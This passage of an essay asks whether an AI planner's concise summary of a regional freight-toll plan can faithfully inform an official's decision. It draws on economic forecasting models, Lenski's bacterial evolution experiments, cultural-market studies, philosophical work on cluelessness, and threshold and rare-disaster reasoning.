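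The Austrian results support the second explanation, and two later models allow a more direct comparison. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz 2026) simulated Austria with about 2,000 workers on a desktop computer. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as normal, the model's growth forecasts were off by an average of 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for Poledna's model of 8.8 million people. Over all nine years, the small model's error was 1.22 points and the large one's was 0.51.

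Neither comparison is quite fair. Identifying the normal years requires hindsight, and a constant guess of 2% growth would have been off by only 0.54 in those years. Meanwhile, the version of Poledna's model in this comparison used the true figures for trade and public spending.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, used one agent for every 1,000 real people or firms. They fitted the unknown numbers in the agents' rules to past data, which Poledna's team had not done. In 33 of 38 countries, their model had lower errors than both the single equation and a model of the Austrian type on all five quantities they forecast. Five of the seven fitted numbers that mattered most concern how firms decide how much to produce. They also added a housing market and more realistic households, so some of the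 gain may come from that added detail. It can't come from simulating more people, because they simulated far fewer.

Detail did help in some cases. The Stockholm model needed queues to predict queuing times, and the Oxford model needed separate industries to follow shortages from one to another. Hommes and Poledna, in *Forecasting economic crises*, argue that detail matters most in a crisis, because the approximations in standard models remove the feedback loops through which crises grow. In each case the added detail describes a mechanism that the researchers had reason to think important.

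This evidence doesn't show that societies are reducible. Someone who ran rule 30 with one of its eight cases wrong would soon get a completely different pattern, however carefully they updated every cell. A simulation of 8.8 million people with the wrong rules can fail in the same way, and we can't tell from its errors whether the right rules would have a shortcut. The record suggests that ignorance about behavior and outside events limits today's predictions before irreducibility would. The Stockholm forecast also shows that some effects of a new policy are predictable without simulating individuals.

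The published record probably makes the models look better than they are. Jaraiz's unusually full account shows how large this bias could be. In an early test on 15 countries, the same model came within half a point of actual growth for five of them, including Australia and the United Kingdom. It was wrong by more than three points for five others, and it predicted 10.1% growth for the Czech Republic, where actual growth was 1.8%. A paper that reported only the first five would have made the model look very accurate. In a later test on Germany, the forecasts were too high in all nine years, by 3.7 points on average, while guessing 2% every year would have been off by about one point.

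The planner can counter this bias by recording its forecasts before the outcomes are known and reporting all of them. It can also compare its detailed model with a simple one. If both predict that a toll will divert about 250 lorries a day from the coast road, the official has some reason to believe the forecast. If the simple model predicts 250 and the detailed one predicts 60, the summary should state which assumption causes the gap, for example that most hauliers have contracts fixing their route. The official can then check that assumption with a few hauliers.

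## Whether the outcomes people care about depend on small details

Stockholm's planners forecast roughly how much traffic a toll would remove, but such a forecast doesn't show which shops will close for lack of customers or whose ambulance will arrive late. Those details matter only if a single closed shop or late ambulance could change the mind of the official reviewing the freight plan.

### Sorting the official's questions

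A conscientious official might ask ten things about the plan:

| Question | What the answer depends on | The most a summary can honestly give |
|---|---|---|
| How many containers will go by rail? | Train capacity and prices | A figure with a range |
| How many people will die on the roads? | Many separate accidents | A figure with a range |
| Will the average household be better off? | Prices and jobs across the region | A figure with a range |
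| Can the council undo the plan? | The kinds of action in it | A list of the steps it can't undo |
| Is the plan legal? | Its text, and its effect on the worst-hit home | Yes, if a rule protects every home |
| Will lorries jam the hospital road? | How close traffic comes to the road's capacity | A probability |
| Will the port's largest shipping line leave? | One board's decision | A probability, with weak support |
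| Could there be a disaster? | One accident | A small probability |
| Which families will have to move? | Thousands of private circumstances | Groups at higher risk |
| Will the region be better off in 50 years? | Nearly everything | Reasons on both sides |

Many of these answers are coarse, meaning that very different detailed histories would lead to the same one. Suppose 50 people a year die on the region's roads, and the plan would lower the expected number to 45, or 450 over ten years instead of 500. Most crashes are unrelated to one another, so chance typically moves a ten-year total by only about 20. The planner can therefore write "about 450" without predicting individual crashes. It is easier still to tell whether the council can undo a step, because that depends on the kind of step. For example, no council can restore a row of old houses after demolishing them.

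There is also a moral argument for basing decisions on coarse outcomes. It would be corrupt for an official to turn against a plan that will ruin a haulier only on learning that the haulier is a cousin. Officials are supposed to ignore many details about who gains and who loses, so a summary without names may lead to a better decision than full knowledge would. This is a problem for the definition of a faithful summary, which treats the decision under full knowledge as the standard. The standard should probably be the decision an official would reach knowing everything that an official may properly consider.

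But totals can also hide things that an impartial official should consider. Suppose the 50 lives saved come from 120 fewer deaths on the valley road and 70 more on the coast road. People on the coast road can fairly complain that the council has endangered them to benefit others. Many people think this complaint has force even when the total improves, because they see rights as protecting individuals against such trades. The planner could still report the problem in one line, since a road is a coarse category. Reporting it is harder when the complaint depends on unrecorded facts, such as a kidney patient's need to cross the coast road three times a week for dialysis.

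Legal outcomes can depend just as much on individual cases. Suppose the law limits night-time noise at every home. If lorries changing gear on a steep bend push the noise at one house over the limit, the plan is in breach, and a judge could suspend the tolls for everybody. The planner can address this with a rule that covers every home, such as requiring the council to reroute lorries wherever a meter shows too much noise. The rule takes one sentence whether the region has 40 homes or 40,000, and nobody has to predict which homes will need it.

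### Running history more than once

We can't usually tell whether a small event changed history, because history runs only once. Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria, however. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, from almost identical cells. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a flask of fresh liquid, where the bacteria grow until they run out of glucose, their food. At this rate, they go through nearly seven generations a day. The laboratory also freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers can restart a population from many points in its past.

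Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports that over 50,000 generations a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Someone who had measured three populations could have predicted the fitness of most others quite well. The populations' mutations varied much more. Helpful mutations kept appearing in the same genes, but two populations almost never had exactly the same one.

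The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on it and grew several times larger. None of the other 11 had evolved this ability after 66,000 generations.

The ability might have come from a single very rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have required a particular history. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes a test in which researchers restarted the population from 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation must have made it possible, more than 10,000 generations before it first appeared.

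Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 citrate-eating mutants within 100 generations by feeding the bacteria citrate and little or nothing else. They concluded that the ability was rare only because of the conditions in Lenski's experiment. Leon and colleagues (2018) help explain both results in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. A weak ability to use citrate can apparently arise at any time, but where glucose is available, the mutants have to survive competition long enough to gain a second mutation that makes the ability really useful.

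Outcomes may therefore depend less on details when the pressure is stronger. If the tolls make the valley road almost unaffordable, the planner can be confident that hauliers will find another way to the port. If they make it only slightly more expensive, whether anybody sets up a barge service may depend on who happens to meet whom.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such experiments and found that separate populations often reach similar fitness, while their traits and genes differ more. Populations that are equally fit where they evolved also often differ in fitness under new conditions. Likewise, two versions of the freight region might have the same traffic and incomes in year ten, although in one the port depends on a single customer. A summary of traffic and incomes would not include this difference, which would show only when that customer left.

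People also copy one another, which can magnify small accidents. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see each song's download count, which started at zero and included only downloads by earlier visitors to the same world.

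In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among visitors who chose without seeing the counts. But different songs succeeded in different worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later described a song that ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. The differences between worlds grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made the counts more prominent.

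More information about the songs or the listeners would not have removed these differences, because all eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners. A forecaster could still have predicted that a few songs would take a large share of the downloads, and that the worst songs would not be among them. The same may be true of warehouses. If three towns on the coast road are equally suitable and firms like to be near other firms, the planner can predict that one town will attract most of the warehouses, but not which. The region's total income may be about the same whichever town it is, but the location will matter a great deal to the three mayors.

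If the summary names one of the three towns, firms may move there because they expect others to, so the forecast itself might determine which town wins. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts showed people download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs recovered.

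### Individual lives and individual deaths

The official may also want to know which families will have to move. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran a contest to test how well anyone can predict outcomes like this. They used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They then had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

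Salganik and Lundberg's team scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. A simple model that used four facts about each family did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

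If 60 out of 1,000 families will be evicted, a model with a score of 0.05 might assign a 22% risk to 100 families and a risk of about 4% to the other 900. About 22 of the evictions would then be in the high-risk group and about 38 in the low-risk group. Yet anyone who knows that the usual rate is 6% can predict the total to within about 15 evictions.

Today's AI systems might do somewhat better than the teams of 2017. But teams with very different methods made large errors on the same families, which suggests that the data lacked the necessary facts. That explanation is closer to Hayek's than to Wolfram's. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been hard to predict. They concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind,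 even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

A leader's death might change the course of a country, though most people's misfortunes don't. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Once an attack is under way, luck largely determines whether the leader dies, so countries where the attempt failed can serve as a comparison group.

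A country whose autocrat was assassinated was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt, and on average the change lasted. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. Jones and Olken conclude that small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history.

If killing an autocrat never prevents a move toward democracy, the 13-point figure also implies that in about seven cases out of eight the country would have gone the same way that year whether or not the leader died. The figure is only a rough estimate, because there were so few deaths to study.

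In the freight region, the closest equivalent to a national leader may be the board of the port's largest shipping line, which could vote to stay or leave. A summary can give the likely traffic and jobs in each case in two lines, and the official can then judge whether the plan is acceptable in both. This stops working if many such events matter, because ten independent yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways.

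### Effects that nobody can trace

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that almost everything we do has enormous effects that nobody can foresee. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Hitler. As MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarizes the argument, actions that affect which people will exist normally have vast consequences that are impossible to trace. Many of the most serious actions affect who will exist, and a great many trivial ones lead to other actions that do, so the consequences we can foresee are only "a drop in the ocean".

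The freight plan would change the length of thousands of people's trips home by a minute or so, and a delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives. After a century, many people in the region would be ones who would not have existed under the old tolls. Some would do great good and others great harm.

This is a problem for the idea of a faithful summary. If full knowledge of the consequences includes everything those people will do, even a perfect ten-year forecast may lead the official to the right decision only about half the time. The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts this much in *Cluelessness* (2016), where she argues that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one action will actually turn out better than another.

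Greaves rejects two reasons for thinking that distant effects don't matter. The first is that effects fade over time, like ripples on a pond. But a different child will have different children, so the number of lives affected grows. The second is that good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose a plan has 10,000 distant effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. They will add up to exactly zero less than 1% of the time, and on average the total will be about 80 away from zero. If the benefit we can foresee is worth 1, the distant effects will almost always outweigh it.

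Greaves proposes deciding by what we have reason to expect. We can imagine that approving the plan leads to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible that rejecting it does, so this possibility makes no difference to the comparison. She calls this kind of uncertainty *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

This reasoning uses a version of the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities if we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory answers. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf we have never seen, we could give it a one-half chance of being red, since it is either red or not red. But if we list ten possible colors, the chance is one in ten. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. We rightly use it for a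 coin we know nothing about, and she thinks the dictator is a similar case.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of an action will tend to be better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Its evaluators count the children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments rest on different evidence, so we can't assume that they balance.

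An AI system's plan for a region is usually a case of complex cluelessness, and Greaves's examples include large government policies. The official can ignore how a minute's delay affects who is born. But cheaper freight may bring in industries that keep young people in the region, or it may make the region dependent on a trade that later collapses. There is some evidence for each possibility.

The planner could hide this problem by choosing a probability itself. Suppose the plan's ordinary benefits are worth €40 million, and greater dependence on the port will eventually add €200 million if trade holds up and cost €150 million if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that trade holds up, the plan's expected value in millions of euros is

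*40 + 200p − 150(1 − p) = 350p − 110.*

If the planner assumes that *p* is 60%, it will report a gain of €100 million. If it assumes 20%, it will report a loss of €40 million. Greaves suggests describing someone in this position as having a range of probabilities instead of one, and a range from 20% to 60% would allow both results. A better summary would state that the plan is worthwhile only if the chance that trade holds up is above about 31%, and give the main reasons to think the chance is higher or lower. This would add only a few lines and leave the judgment to the official.

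Philosophers disagree about how serious cluelessness is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown 2014) is more optimistic. It argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we can follow those patterns. This works best when there are many similar cases. An official could find out how 50 earlier toll schemes turned out, but few of them will have had 7,200 tolls. Greaves points out that people choose jobs and decide whether to have children under the same kind of uncertainty, and most aren't paralyzed by it.

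### Thresholds and rare disasters

A small detail can also decide a large outcome when the system is close to a threshold. Suppose the junction by the hospital can handle 60 vehicles an hour. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time to get through is 1/(60 − arrivals) hours. With 50 arrivals an hour it is six minutes, with 55 it is 12 minutes, and with 59 it is an hour. An error of four vehicles an hour in the planner's forecast hardly matters if the forecast is 20, but may decide whether an ambulance arrives in time if the forecast is 55.

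The planner can respond by reporting the chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose the hospital road jams on any night when more than 1,000 lorries use it, and the nightly number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. If the average is 900, the road will jam on about 2% of nights, or eight nights a year. If the average is 950, it will jam on 16% of nights, and if it is 980, on 34%. The planner can calculate these percentages from just the average and the standard deviation, even though whether the road jams on a particular night depends on which lorries come.

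For an event that repeats, this is usually all the official needs, although it won't help a patient who needs an ambulance on a bad night. The decision is harder when the region can cross a threshold only once. If the hospital will close for good once it has too few patients, a 16% chance of closure covers two futures that the official may judge in opposite ways. The official can still set a rule, such as rejecting any plan with more than a 1% chance of closing the hospital. This is reasonable, but the official will sometimes reject a plan that would have done no harm.

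An average can hide rare but important disasters. On 24 March 1999, a lorry carrying margarine and flour caught fire in the Mont Blanc Tunnel between France and Italy. The fire killed 39 people and closed the tunnel for three years, which diverted a large share of Alpine freight.

Suppose the freight plan sends more lorries through a tunnel and adds one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such a fire. Over ten years, the expected number of extra deaths is about 0.4, which is easy to miss in a table where the plan saves 50 lives. If the summary adds one line, "a 1% chance of a fire that kills about 40 people", the official might ask for a minimum distance between lorries.

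The summary can't list every rare disaster. If 500 unrelated disasters each have a one in 1,000 chance of happening within ten years, the chance that at least one happens is 39%. So something serious that the summary doesn't mention may well happen, even if it was reasonable to leave out each disaster. The planner could give the combined chance in one sentence. But for disasters that have never happened, such as an attacker taking over the toll system and sending every lorry down one road, the probabilities would be guesses, and probably nobody would notice if they were ten times too low.

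### Finding out which details matter

Researchers could measure how often an official's decision depends on details. The planner would simulate the ten years of the freight plan 1,000 times with the same list of tolls, varying the weather, accidents and bankruptcies. It would also simulate the region without the plan. Each official would read detailed accounts of 40 of these histories and decide for each whether they would have approved the plan had they known this would happen.

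If an official approves the plan in 39 of the 40 histories, small details hardly affect the decision. If the official approves it in only 24, their decision depends on something that differs between the histories, and researchers can look for a macro-variable that predicts it. If that variable is, say, the number of nights on which the hospital road jams, the summary should give the chance of many such nights. But if officials reject the plan because of a different person or accident each time, and no short list of variables predicts their decisions, a short summary can't be faithful for them.

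Like any ensemble, these simulations would miss whatever the modelers left out. A simulation of Lenski's bacteria without citrate as a possible food would never have produced the one population that evolved to eat it. So researchers should also use real cases. Officials could read everything now on record about 100 completed transport schemes, including court cases and local newspaper reports, and for each one, name the fact that would most affect whether they approved it. Other people would judge whether a two-page summary could have included that fact as a figure, a probability or a rule. Hindsight makes surprises look predictable, so these judges should see only documents from before the scheme's approval.
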